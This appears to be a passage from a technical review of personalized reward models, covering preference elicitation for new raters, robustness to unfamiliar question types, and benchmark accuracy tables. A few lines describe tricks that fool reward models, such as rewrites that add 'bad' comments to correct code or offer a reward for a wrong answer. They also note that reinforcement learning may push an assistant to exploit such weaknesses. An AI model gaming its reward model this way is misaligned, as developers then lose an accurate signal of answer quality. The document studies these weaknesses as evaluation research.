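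In the test, participants compared GPT-4o's default answer with a personalized revision of it. The researchers couldn't fine-tune GPT-4o, so they generated many revisions with random traits and used the one that PReF scored highest for each participant. The personalized answers had a win rate of 67%, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%. Some participants preferred them almost every time, while others were close to indifferent.

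This is a good result for features that were never fitted to a real person's choices. But, as in FSPO's human study, some of the advantage may have come from answers that anyone would have preferred. PReF's study also had no group that answered random questions, so the evidence that choosing the questions helps still comes from simulation.

### Learning which preferences go together

PReF begins each interview without assuming which tastes are common. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAPE (called Pep in an earlier version), a method that learns from earlier users which preferences tend to occur together. CAPE asks directly about criteria, such as whether the user wants a conversational tone, rather than showing pairs of answers. The paper's lead author also led the work on LoRe.

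The offline stage fits a simple statistical model to complete preference profiles. When a new user answers a question, the method updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

P(type | answer) ∝ P(answer | type) × P(type)

Suppose 40% of users are of a formal type, of whom 10% want a conversational tone and 90% want formal definitions. Of the other 60%, 70% want a conversational tone and 20% want formal definitions. If a new user rejects a conversational tone, the chance that they are the formal type rises from 40% to 67%. The chance that they want formal definitions also rises, from 48% to 67%, even though they weren't asked about definitions. CAPE asks the question with either the highest expected information gain or the most uncertain answer. After five questions, it predicts the user's whole profile, and GPT-4.1 writes an answer to suit it. The main experiments use a linear regression instead of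 types, but each answer still informs predictions about the user's other preferences.

The tests used 100 problems in each of four subjects, with 50 simulated users per problem. Each user cared about only two to four criteria, and the model could ask about 15. The scores below, which are not pairwise accuracy, are scaled so that a generic answer scores 0 and an answer written with full knowledge of the user's profile scores 100.

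| Subject | Population average, no questions | Reinforcement learning | CAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Medicine** | 73.2 | 71.4 | 77.4 |
| **Mathematics** | 74.3 | 76.2 | 80.1 |
| **Social reasoning** | 82.1 | 71.3 | 87.3 |
| **Common sense** | 72.4 | 55.2 | 78.2 |
| **Average** | **75.5** | **68.5** | **80.8** |

For the reinforcement-learning comparison, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to ask five questions, with a reward based on the final answer. On mathematics, it asked every user the same questions. On the other subjects, when two users gave different answers to the same question, its next question differed only 21% to 28% of the time, compared with 39% to 62% for CAPE. In one medical example, the Llama model asked eight users with different preferences the same first three questions, and each user had no strong preference on four of the five criteria it asked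 about.

Bose and colleagues blame the sparse reward. There are 360,360 ways to choose and order five of 15 questions, and a single score at the end doesn't show which question helped. A fixed list that does reasonably well on average is easy to find. CAPE learned from the same profiles, but in a form that shows each user's position on each criterion.

The questions account for only part of the 12-point gap. Giving everyone the population's average preferences, without asking anything, beat reinforcement learning in three of four subjects, and CAPE's five questions added about five points. Choosing the questions adaptively closed 24% of the gap to a perfect profile, compared with 21% for random questions, which saves about one question. Most of CAPE's advantage therefore comes from knowing how preferences correlate. The comparison with reinforcement learning covers only one training algorithm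 and one small model from 2024, so it is weak evidence about what reinforcement learning could do with a better algorithm or model.

### Tests on real people

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest direct comparison of chosen and random questions. Its method, UserAlign, finds the best of a fixed set of candidate answers to one question. It repeatedly shows the person the current favorite and the candidate that could still beat it by the most. After each choice, it discards the weights that would have predicted the opposite choice.

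They recruited 960 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Half played an assigned persona and half followed their own tastes. The table shows how often, in percent, those who followed their own tastes preferred the selected answer or image to the model's default.

| Task | Comparisons | Random pairs | Pairs chosen by UserAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Food suggestions** | 5 | 73.3 | 79.2 |
| **Food suggestions** | 10 | 76.7 | 85.8 |
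| **Generated images** | 10 | 78.3 | 79.8 |
| **Generated images** | 20 | 79.2 | 82.4 |

A randomly selected candidate won only 42% to 44% of the time, so even random questions helped a lot. Chosen questions did better than random ones in every row and in all four comparisons with personas. But each figure in the table has a standard error of three to four points, and none of the four differences is more than twice its standard error. The benefit of choosing questions is probably real, but smaller than in PReF's simulation.

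UserAlign's task is also easier than a reward model's, because it selects from the same set of answers it learns about. Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, tested whether what a method learns from a few choices applies to new requests. Twenty people each judged the same 600 pairs of app screens made by language models. The method models a new rater as a mixture of these people, updates the mixture by Bayes' rule after each choice, and selects the next question with the highest expected information gain.

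Peng and colleagues left out one person at a time to act as the newcomer. Accuracy was 61.12% before the newcomer answered any questions and 62.05% after eight, compared with 56.46% for a general evaluator of app screens. Other people's judgments thus added nearly five points, and the newcomer's eight answers added less than one more.

Peng and colleagues then tried the system on 12 new people. It won 60.35% of its comparisons with other systems, while a language-model judge that read each person's written description of their tastes won 50.9%. Both selected from the same candidate screens. Peng and colleagues attribute the improvement to the newcomer's eight choices. Their offline results suggest that the other 20 people's judgments may have contributed more, and the study didn't include a version without the newcomer's choices.

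Early questions can be more informative when answers are strongly related. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) simulated interviews using the World Values Survey answers of 848 American and British participants. The system chose each question by how much it was expected to reveal about the answers the system had to predict, and stopped when the best remaining question was expected to reveal too little compared with the first. It asked an average of about eight of the 131 questions and achieved 94% of the accuracy gain that the full questionnaire would have given. One question gave 44% of that gain, and two gave 70%.

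The gain was small, however. A standard adaptive test achieved 42% of it, and Xu and colleagues report that their method was 1.65 percentage points more accurate than that test. This implies that the full questionnaire improved accuracy by only about three points. On a different survey of 858 Americans, the method stopped after about eight of 33 questions and achieved 62.5% of the gain, statistically no better than the standard test.

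### When answers are noisy

People often change their minds. In the retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the ten participants chose the same answer again in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared ratings that people gave to similar questions and answers. The median PRISM participant's scores differed by at least 15 points in more than half of these comparisons, though some similar answers may have deserved different scores.

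A rater who agrees with themselves 68% of the time picks their usual favorite 80% of the time, as in the earlier example, and each choice provides at most 0.28 bits. Telling 16 equally common kinds of rater apart requires 4 bits, so it would take at least 15 questions instead of four.

Noise is a particular risk for UserAlign because it treats every choice as certain. With this rate of error, the chance that ten choices in a row all match the rater's usual preferences is 11%, and a single mistake can permanently rule out the correct weights. As the method nears its final pick, it may also have to ask about answers that the rater likes almost equally, where choices are least reliable. Pădurean and colleagues argue that preferences are usually clear and stable within a short session on one task. Their participants' results suggest that treating choices as certain works well enough in that setting,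 but it would be harder to justify for weights that a developer intends to keep for months.

### Questions that differ from real use

What people say or choose in an interview may not match what they choose elsewhere. CAPE's questions about criteria are quick to answer, but people may not know what they want until they see it. In Peng and colleagues' study, some participants who described their taste as minimal picked denser screens when the extra information made browsing easier. Xu and colleagues caution that general values predict everyday behavior only modestly, and their own tests covered only survey answers and opinions on survey topics.

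Comparing complete answers avoids some of this, but the most informative pairs may be unusual. PReF looks for pairs of answers at opposite extremes of some combination of features. A person's choice between a very formal answer and a very chatty one may not reveal much about how they would choose between two ordinary answers that differ slightly in tone.

### The burden on the rater

Peng and colleagues estimate that eight comparisons of app screens take two to three minutes. A UserAlign session lasted about seven and a half minutes on average, including the final test, and the method starts again with every new question. PReF's weights carry over to later questions, so its 15 comparisons make more sense for someone who will use an assistant often.

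Comparisons can be much more tiring than this. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) tested ways for people with paralysis to tell an assistive robot what they prefer. Participants completed only about 41 comparisons of robot behavior in 30 minutes and became severely fatigued. Giving feedback in their own words took about six minutes. The comparison method had to go through pairs exhaustively, so a system that chose its questions would have needed fewer comparisons.

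Telling people what a question is about may also help. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), 12 people taught a simulated robot to carry a mug by choosing between movements. In some rounds, the robot first told them which aspect it was unsure about, such as its distance from a laptop. This made the questions easier, reduced the workload and improved what the robot learned. But some participants disliked having to concentrate on one aspect when they wanted to balance several. In simulation, continuing to ask about a single aspect eventually made performance worse, because the answers didn't show how much that aspect mattered relative to the others.

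### Starting from the wrong population

CAPE and the method of Peng and colleagues both depend on earlier users being similar to new ones. Suppose 95% of the earlier users were like Lena and 5% like Sam, and a newcomer has Sam's tastes. Each time the newcomer picks a short answer over a long one, the model's odds in favor of Sam's tastes quadruple. The odds start at 1 to 19, so they favor Sam's tastes only after three such choices in a row.

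The pair with one long and one short answer provides 0.28 bits of information with a 50/50 starting belief, but only 0.06 bits with a 95/5 belief. With the 95/5 belief, a method that maximizes information gain will therefore tend to ask about something else. So a mistaken starting belief affects which questions the method asks as well as how it interprets the answers.

One remedy is to use population data later. *GUIDE* (2026) describes an interview system that withholds it during the first stage, so that the questions don't drift towards the average person's concerns. Another remedy, from Merker and colleagues, is to keep the starting beliefs that seem reliable and erase the rest. Their robot begins with beliefs from human demonstrations, which can be misleading about aspects the demonstrator neglected. Erasing the beliefs about those aspects and assuming that irrelevant objects don't matter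 improved simulated performance by 13% on average after five questions.

A developer without earlier users can ask a language model for a starting estimate, as *Agentic-Priors* (2026) does. But the model understated its uncertainty. Its ranges were so narrow that the researchers had to widen them about 16-fold before a few real choices could change the result.

Population data provided most of the accuracy in both CAPE's tests and Peng and colleagues' offline test, so discarding it altogether would lose much of that accuracy. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), which included a study of 34 people, suggests that population data can identify the dimensions on which people differ but not which way a particular person leans. A developer could therefore use it to decide what to ask a newcomer while keeping the starting belief about their answers broad.

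## Unfamiliar question types

What a reward model learns about a new rater is useful only if the model can still measure the qualities that person cares about. Methods for new raters generally rely on the assumption that a feature that measured detail in answers about cooking will also measure detail in answers about tax law. A recommender system relies on a similar assumption when it computes a new film's vector from its description. For reward models, this assumption can fail when the type of question changes, even if the rater has made thousands of choices.

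### Four changes and what they do to a shortcut

A question type can be unfamiliar because the topic, task, or language is new, because a different model wrote the answers, or because people judge the answers by a new standard. These changes often occur together but cause different kinds of problems.

The loss of accuracy on unfamiliar question types is easiest to see in a reward model that has learned a shortcut, a surface feature that happened to match people's choices in training. Suppose raters picked the longer of two answers in 75% of the training pairs because the longer answers were usually more thorough. A model that always scores the longer answer higher will be right 75% of the time on similar pairs. On other types of questions, its accuracy will equal the share of pairs in which people prefer the longer answer.

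| Change | A shortcut based on length | A shortcut based on friendly tone |
|---|---|---|
| **New topic or task** | In arithmetic, a wrong answer can be as long as a right one, so accuracy falls towards 50%. | Warmth that suits advice about grief may be irrelevant in a legal summary. |
| **New language** | It mostly survives, because the longer answer usually stays longer in translation. | It may disappear if the model learned to recognize friendliness from particular English phrases. |
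| **Answers from a different model** | If the new model makes every answer long, length no longer separates good from bad. | If every answer opens with a compliment, neither has an advantage. |
| **New standard** | If people now want brevity, the shortcut is reversed and accuracy falls below 50%. | If people now want neutral analysis, friendliness counts against an answer. |

Only a new standard for judging answers changes which answer is right while the text stays the same. Movva and colleagues' model trained on Arena votes had this problem on safety questions, and understanding the answers better would not have helped, because the benchmark rewarded some of the refusals that Arena visitors disliked.

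### Early tests

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment that separated changes in the question from changes in the answers. The researchers used an OpenAssistant reward model and machine-translated Reddit posts, their summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. TheSummaries came from the dataset collected by Stiennon and colleagues, and the results are averaged over the three languages. The calibration error in the last column is the typical gap, in percentage points, between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

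| Post | Summaries | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **English** | English | 72.3 | 14.5 |
| **Translated** | English | 70.3 | 10.8 |
| **English** | Translated | 65.7 | 20.0 |
| **Translated** | Translated | 64.4 | 19.8 |

Translating the summaries reduced accuracy more than three times as much as translating the posts. Some of that loss may have occurred because the translation software blurred the differences between two summaries. The last row is closest to real use, since few people want a French summary of an English post.

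LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced random words in the posts and summaries. Even when the posts were completely random, accuracy fell less than they expected. The model was evidently taking a kind of shortcut, judging many summaries without much regard to the posts. When the summaries were mildly damaged, accuracy fell faster than confidence, which made the model overconfident, but confidence fell too when the damage was severe.

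In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 pairs of training and test sets to study changes in topic, difficulty and other conditions. A 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to judge answers to Python programming questions was right 84% of the time on American history. But the researchers found that their reward models generally favored text with low perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns high probability. This shortcut works across many subjects because correct answers tend to look more like ordinary internet text than wrong ones do.

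One question written to expose failures asks for an animal that barks and forbids answering in capitals, but offers $100 for using them. Reward models trained on ordinary questions often made mistakes when a question offered a reward for the wrong answer, apparently because they scored answers by what a person would be tempted to write.

Clymer and colleagues designed a measure that gives no credit for the shortcut:

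differential elicitation = (S − Z) / T

S is the model's accuracy on the new type of question after training on the familiar questions, Z is the accuracy of always picking the answer with lower perplexity, and T is the accuracy the model can reach after training on the new type. If S is 60%, Z is 50% and T is 80%, the result is 0.125. Although 60% accuracy looks like partial success, training on the familiar questions added only 10 percentage points, an eighth of the 80% the model can reach.

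The 15 hardest pairs became the GENIES benchmark. Methods that use the model's internal representations directly did better than ordinary fine-tuning, but even these methods scored near or below chance on six of the 15 pairs. The figures are mainly of historical interest because the models date from 2023 and many of the test answers came from ChatGPT, but the distinction between real transfer and a widely useful shortcut still applies.

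The training method can also affect how well a reward model handles unfamiliar questions. Direct preference optimization trains a language model on people's choices without building a separate reward model, but the trained model implies a reward of the kind FSPO uses to score answers. In 2024 experiments, these implied rewards generalized less well to unfamiliar data than separately trained reward models did.

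### Fresh questions from real conversations

Reward models can do well on a benchmark because its questions resemble ones that developers have already used. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) took about 70% of the 1,865 questions in *RewardBench 2* from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots, and checked that the questions didn't overlap with twenty common tests of language models. For most questions, the reward model must score one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

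The questions fall into six domains. Factuality tests whether a model detects errors, and focus tests whether it detects off-topic answers. Precise instruction questions add a condition that a program can check, such as avoiding the letter u. Ties questions have several equally good answers, such as the colors of the rainbow, and a model does well if it scores all of them above the wrong answers and none of them much higher than the others. The table gives scores for five of the leading models in 2025. Gemini, Claude and LMUnit are judge models.

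| Model | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Skywork V2, 8B** | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| **LMUnit, 72B** | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| **QRM-Gemma, 27B** | 78.5 | 37.2 | 70.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 83.2 |
| **Claude Opus 4** | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |

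Precise instructions were the hardest domain for all five models. An answer that avoids the letter u will often sound more awkward than one that ignores the request, so a model that scores general fluency will tend to choose the wrong answer. This resembles the fourth kind of change, in which the question supplies an unusual standard. The domain has only 160 questions, so differences of a few points between models mean little, but the gap between 37% and 66% is far too large to be chance.

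Malik and colleagues report that leading models scored 20 or more points lower than on the original RewardBench, which uses pairs of answers. Much of that drop may come from having to beat three wrong answers instead of one. If its errors are independent, a model that is right on 95% of pairs will beat all three wrong answers about 86% of the time (0.95³). By the same calculation, a score of 41.9% on precise instructions corresponds to about 75% on pairs. The drop therefore doesn't measure the effect of new questions.

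A question can be new without being a new type of question. People often ask chatbots about mathematics and facts, and these subjects are common in preference data. High scores on new questions about them show that a reward model can handle new examples of familiar types, which is necessary for handling unfamiliar types but much easier.

In training experiments, Malik and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could go significantly worse when the answers came from an assistant in a different model family from the reward model, even if the reward model had a high benchmark score. One possible reason is that a reward model is better at judging answers typical of its own family. A developer who changes the assistant may therefore need a new reward model, even if the users and their questions stay the same.

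### The same answers in different words

A reward model whose choices change with small changes in wording is unlikely to cope well with large changes in subject. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of rewriting to the original RewardBench. Some rewrites paraphrase a question and its answers or introduce typing errors. Others add quotation marks, rename the variables in a program, or put irrelevant text before the question. None is meant to change which answer is better, though the more natural ones might.

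Wu and colleagues tested ten leading models, and all types lost accuracy, in many cases falling below the 50% expected from guessing. One test used the mathematics problems in RewardBench, where every correct solution puts its final number in a box and every wrong solution puts it under a heading. When they swapped the two formats without changing the reasoning, a model's accuracy could fall from above 95% to 73%, which means at least 22 points of its accuracy had depended on the format.

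Some of the rewrites are designed to trick the reward model, such as adding the comment "bad" to each line of a correct program. Ordinary users won't do that. But reinforcement learning favors whatever raises the score, so it may lead an assistant to exploit such weaknesses even if no one intends it.

### Gains that stay in one dataset

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao et al., 2026) tests whether improvements on one set of preferences carry over to another. The experiments concern weak-to-strong training, in which a small model supervises a larger one. This stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

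1. They train a small reward model, the teacher, on half of a dataset's human choices.
2. The teacher predicts the choices in the other half, giving a probability for each pair.
3. A larger model, the student, learns from those predictions and never sees the human choices.
4. They test both models on the same dataset and on other datasets of the same broad kind, without any further training.

Three of the datasets concern helpfulness and three harmlessness. The teachers have 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and the students 8 billion. The main measures compare the student's pairwise accuracy with the teacher's:

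- **Raw gain** is the student's accuracy minus the teacher's on the dataset used for training.
- **Out-of-domain gain** is the same difference on another dataset.
- **Net transfer score** is the out-of-domain gain minus any accuracy the student lost, relative to the teacher, on the training dataset.

Suppose the teacher is right 65% of the time on the training data and 60% on a new dataset. A student that scores 68% and 59% has a raw gain of 3 points on the training data but a net transfer score of −1, so its improvement did not carry over to the new dataset. A student that scores 62% and 64% gains 4 points on the new dataset, but its net transfer score is only 1 because it lost 3 points on the training data.

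Improvements on the training dataset sometimes carried over to another dataset and sometimes did not. With Alibaba's Qwen models, ordinary training on Anthropic's harmlessness data produced a raw gain of 1.48 points on that data and a gain of 0.52 on RAIL, another safety dataset. A version of the training that encouraged confident predictions improved results on its own training data, PKU-SafeRLHF, but lost 0.39 points on Anthropic's. Differences this small could be due to chance, since each figure averages only three training runs.

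A third method, SEAM, has the large model write reasons for the small model to choose between. With Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, it gained 9.95 points on Anthropic's helpfulness data but lost 15.67 on HelpSteer3 itself, for a net score of −5.72. The net score is the right measure if the reward model still has to judge the original kind of question, since a developer gains little by replacing one set of errors with another. Otherwise, the 9.95-point gain is the better measure.

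Le and colleagues also report each student's gain over its teacher as a percentage of the gap between the teacher and a large model trained on human choices. One student's figure was 1,537.5%, which can happen when the gap is almost zero. For example, a gain of 1.23 points gives this figure if the gap is 0.08 points. The plain differences in accuracy are much easier to interpret.

The study shows that improvement on one dataset doesn't reliably carry over to another, but it can't show why, because its "domains" are entire datasets that differ in questions, writing style, raters and labeling rules all at once. Some transfer failures may be legitimate disagreements between groups of raters, like the opposite tastes in jokes that Movva and colleagues found. A reward model that gives each response one fixed score can't satisfy both groups.

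### Judging research proposals

Research proposals are an unusual test because their quality is hard to check and experts often disagree about it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well language models predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher prefers. The models are general-purpose models acting as judges, not reward models trained on proposals, so the task tests how well general judgment transfers to evaluating research.

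Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety took part in the study. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

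Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with these labels 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, and the others ranged down to about 41%. The standard error would be about five points if the 92 pairs were independent, but it is larger because the pairs share proposals. Fable 5 was probably better than chance, while the other models were indistinguishable from guessing.

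One cause of the errors was that the models judged proposals by how well they answered the question that prompted them. The researchers and the models had been instructed not to focus on this. When both proposals answered the same question, it was still the main reason for 42% of the models' predictions, judging by their written explanations. Answering the question is a familiar and excellent criterion for most things people ask an assistant to do, but it didn't belong here. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points, though this is only suggestive because it amounts to about three more correct predictions across 18 pairs.

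Reversing the order of the two proposals also changed the models' estimates by up to 25 percentage points. Models whose estimates changed more tended to be less accurate, even when these were averaged over both orders.

The 77% figure makes the human standard look firmer than it is. Before discussion, and without selecting for confidence, the researchers agreed with each other 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Discussion and selecting for confidence together raised agreement to 68%, and requiring a large difference in scores raised it further. In 17% of the disagreements, one person had misread the proposal. In 23%, the two expected the research to turn out differently, and in 21% they weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently. Better prediction of individual tastes could help with the differences in weighting, but not with misreadings, which are noise.

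A commenter on the online forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models in *TASTE* had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes for their first look at 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. The benchmark therefore measures agreement with fairly quick expert judgments, not the ability to pick research that will succeed.

### Training for transfer

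A reward model begins as a language model that has read text on almost every subject, and training it on a narrow set of choices can overwrite some of what it knows. Le and colleagues' remedy, ANCHOR, limits this damage. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model and adds a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = preference loss + λ · (distance between the two models' internal representations)

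The distance is the average squared difference between the numbers the two models compute while processing an answer. A larger λ keeps the new model closer to the old one. The method needs no examples from the unfamiliar domain, and the developer can discard the frozen copy after training.

When the training data came from UltraFeedback, ANCHOR raised the gain on Anthropic's helpfulness data from 0.60 to 4.41 points. On HelpSteer3, the net transfer score rose only from 5.79 to 6.01. Across all settings in the main comparison, ANCHOR was best or tied for best on 41 of 60 measures. In one failure, a Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 improved slightly there but scored 2.61 points below its much smaller teacher on Anthropic's data. The results support keeping some of the original model's knowledge, but that knowledge doesn't include what a new group of raters wants.

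Wu and colleagues instead trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. The table shows accuracy in percent on the original RewardBench questions and on the rewritten ones.

| Category | Standard training, original | Standard training, rewritten | Paraphrase training, original | Paraphrase training, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chat** | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
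| **Hard chat** | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| **Safety** | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| **Reasoning** | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

Training on paraphrases raised accuracy on rewritten questions by three to four points in three categories, and the benefit extended to kinds of rewriting that the training had not included. However, it lowered accuracy on the original questions. On safety, the paraphrase-trained model was less accurate on both the original and rewritten questions. Rewriting lowered its accuracy by 5.8 points instead of 9.2, but the drop was smaller because its accuracy started lower. When Wu and colleagues used the reward models to improve an assistant's answers, the paraphrase-trained one led to better answers in up to 59% of comparisons.

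Domain-invariant training, used in a method called DIAL, uses text from the new domain but no human choices about it. The training loss rewards correct predictions in the familiar domain and penalizes differences between the model's internal representations of familiar and unfamiliar text, so the model has to rely on qualities that look alike in both. For example, if the model learned to detect friendliness from English phrases, the penalty would favor a representation that also covers French ones.

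Using unlabeled text to make two domains look alike to a reward model can help when the topic or language changes but the standard for a good answer stays the same. It can't teach the model a new standard, because unlabeled text contains no evidence of what people prefer. If the training raters wanted thoroughness and users in the new domain want brevity, this method will transfer the preference for thoroughness more effectively. A developer still needs at least some of people's choices between responses in the new domain to check whether the standard has changed.

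### Reasoning, evidence and written criteria

A judge model can reason about each question before giving a verdict instead of relying on patterns from training. This should help most when the better answer is the correct one. In RewardBench 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.8% on mathematics, 12 points above the reward model with the best overall average, but 80.5% on focus, 18 points below that model. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in size and training. Claude Opus 4, also used as a judge, had no such advantage in mathematics.

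TASTE gives a cleaner comparison because it tests the same model at different levels of reasoning effort. Fable 5 was right 48% of the time at low effort and 60% at the highest. When it scored proposals one at a time, more effort raised its accuracy from 46% to 58%. But no other model gained from more effort in both formats, and more reasoning won't lead to the right answer if the model is using the wrong criterion.

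Some errors come from missing knowledge rather than poor reasoning. If a judge's training data didn't cover a drug, longer reasoning won't let it determine whether an answer about the drug's side effects is accurate. OpenReward and similar systems let the judge look up evidence before it gives a verdict, so it depends less on its training. That evidence would help little in predicting whether a rater will like the answer's tone.

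Written criteria let a developer adapt to a new standard by changing a sentence instead of collecting thousands of new choices. In TASTE, most models did better with the researchers' instructions than without them. But the models still focused too much on the original question despite an instruction not to, which shows the limit of this approach. Someone also has to write the criteria, and the disagreements over importance and novelty suggest that experts may agree on a list of criteria but weight its items differently.

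A reference answer is a good answer, already written or checked by someone, that the judge can compare with the response it is grading. For a mathematics problem, the judge then only has to check whether two results match, which is much easier than solving the problem. For open questions, the comparison also depends on the taste of whoever wrote the reference answer. If the reference answer is long and formal, a judge may mark down a short, friendly answer that the user would have preferred.

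### Recognizing unfamiliar inputs

If a reward model could tell when a question or answer was unlike its training data, a developer could send those cases to people. LeVine and colleagues tried a simple method that needs only the two scores, r₁ and r₂:

energy = −log( e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) )

Scores of 2 and 1 give an energy of −2.3, and scores of −1 and −2 give 0.7. The model is equally confident in both cases about which answer is better, but the higher energy in the second counts as a sign that the text is unfamiliar.

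A randomly chosen unfamiliar pair had a higher energy than a familiar one 63% of the time when posts were translated, 73% when summaries were translated and 77% when both were. Guessing would give 50%. Energy separates the two groups too weakly for routine use. With translated summaries, a threshold that classifies 95% of one group correctly misclassifies 71% of the other.

This method may be unreliable because the energy depends on the overall level of the scores for a question, which ordinary training on pairs doesn't determine. Only the difference between two scores affects a prediction, so a model might give low scores to all answers about tax simply because nothing in training prevented it.

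A reward model's confidence in its choices isn't a safe substitute for measuring its accuracy. LeVine and colleagues found that their model was most overconfident on answers that were only somewhat unusual, which a developer is least likely to notice. A small set of human choices from each new area would give more reliable evidence. A few hundred pairs are enough to tell whether accuracy is 60% or 75%, far fewer than are needed to train a new model.

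Sending a case to people also assumes that they are a better guide than the reward model. For research proposals, one quick opinion would have been a poor guide, because the researchers' initial agreement was 53%. The TASTE results support asking people who are confident about the subject and letting them discuss it, which takes much more effort than a click.

### A new rater and a new question type

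When the rater and the type of question are both new, a personalized model has to rely on features learned from other people's choices on other subjects, and estimate the rater's weights from whatever that person has judged so far. Either the features or the weights can fail, and each failure has a different remedy.

The rater from the earlier example has weights of 0.2 for detail and 1.0 for friendliness after a choice about an everyday question. The next question is a request for a legal summary. Answer A is again one point more detailed and one point less friendly than B.

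| What happens on the legal question | Model's chance for A | True chance for A |
|---|---|---|
| **Features and weights both carry over** | 31% | 31% |
| **The friendliness feature doesn't register in legal writing** | 55% | 31% |
| **This rater dislikes friendliness in legal writing (true weight −1.0)** | 31% | 77% |

In the second row, the features register a difference in detail but none in friendliness, so the model predicts A. More choices from this rater won't help, because no weight can act on a difference the friendliness feature doesn't measure. The developer needs better features. In the third row, the features work, but the rater's taste depends on the subject. A few choices about legal writing would correct the weights, while a hundred more about cooking would increase the model's confidence in the wrong prediction.

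The third row also shows that personalization can make predictions worse. Before the rater made any choices, the starting weights of 0.8 and 0.4 correctly favored A, giving it a 60% chance. To reduce this risk, a model could move a rater's weights back towards the average when the subject changes, and move them further if other raters' weights have carried over poorly between the same two subjects.

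The usual tests of unseen raters don't measure how well a rater's weights carry over to a new topic, because their adaptation examples and test questions come from the same mixture of topics. A proper test would fit a rater's weights on one topic and use them to predict that person's choices on another. It would then compare their accuracy with that of the pooled model and of weights fitted to the same number of choices on the second topic. If the pooled model is right 62% of the time, the weights from the first topic 63% and the weights from the second 66%, a quarter of the possible benefit has carried over. To cover the hardest case, researchers would also have to remove the second topic from the data used to train the features.

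In a related experiment in TASTE, Baig and colleagues gave models examples of the researchers' judgments on some questions and tested them on proposals written for others. The examples helped some models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but others, such as Opus 5, did no better than with the written instructions alone. The models' explanations often relied on crude rules about which techniques a particular researcher liked. But a researcher who praised a technique in one proposal may have liked the idea behind it, and the same technique could be a poor choice for a different problem. All the questions were about AI safety, so they differed less from each other than questions about cooking differ from questions about law.

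PRISM can be used to test larger changes in question type because its participants held three kinds of conversation. Researchers could fit weights to choices from one kind, such as conversations about values, and predict choices in another. Each person made only a few choices, but averaging over more than a thousand people would help make up for that. *PRISM-X* went further by including emotional wellbeing, a domain absent from its training data. TL;DR has far more choices per person, but they all concern summaries of Reddit posts, so it can't show whether someone's taste in summaries predicts their taste in advice.

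## Measured gains for real people

In the broadest comparison on real raters, the best personalized reward model was one to two percentage points more accurate than a pooled one. Cai and colleagues tested Meta Reward Modeling and the main alternatives on the same PRISM and TL;DR raters. They trained each method on 20 random splits of the raters into seen and unseen halves and averaged the results. For most of the methods, Skywork-Reward, an open reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, first converts the answers into numerical representations. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the TL;DR columns differ in how many choices each seen rater supplied.

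| Method | PRISM, seen | PRISM, unseen | TL;DR (100), seen | TL;DR (100), unseen | TL;DR (150), unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Skywork-Reward V1, no further training** | 59.5 | 59.5 | 62.6 | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| **Pooled model** | 64.3 | 64.2 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| **PAL** | 61.7 | 61.4 | 65.8 | 65.9 | 66.7 |
| **LoRe** | 63.0 | 63.1 | 68.1 | 68.6 | 68.8 |
| **VPL** | 64.6 | 64.0 | 67.6 | 67.7 | 67.9 |
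| **GPO** | 64.2 | 64.2 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 68.6 |
| **SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned** | 64.3 | 64.5 | 68.2 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| **Meta Reward Modeling, from V1** | 64.8 | 64.9 | 68.7 | 69.0 | 69.5 |
| **Meta Reward Modeling, from V2** | 65.3 | 65.2 | 69.6 | 69.6 | 69.8 |

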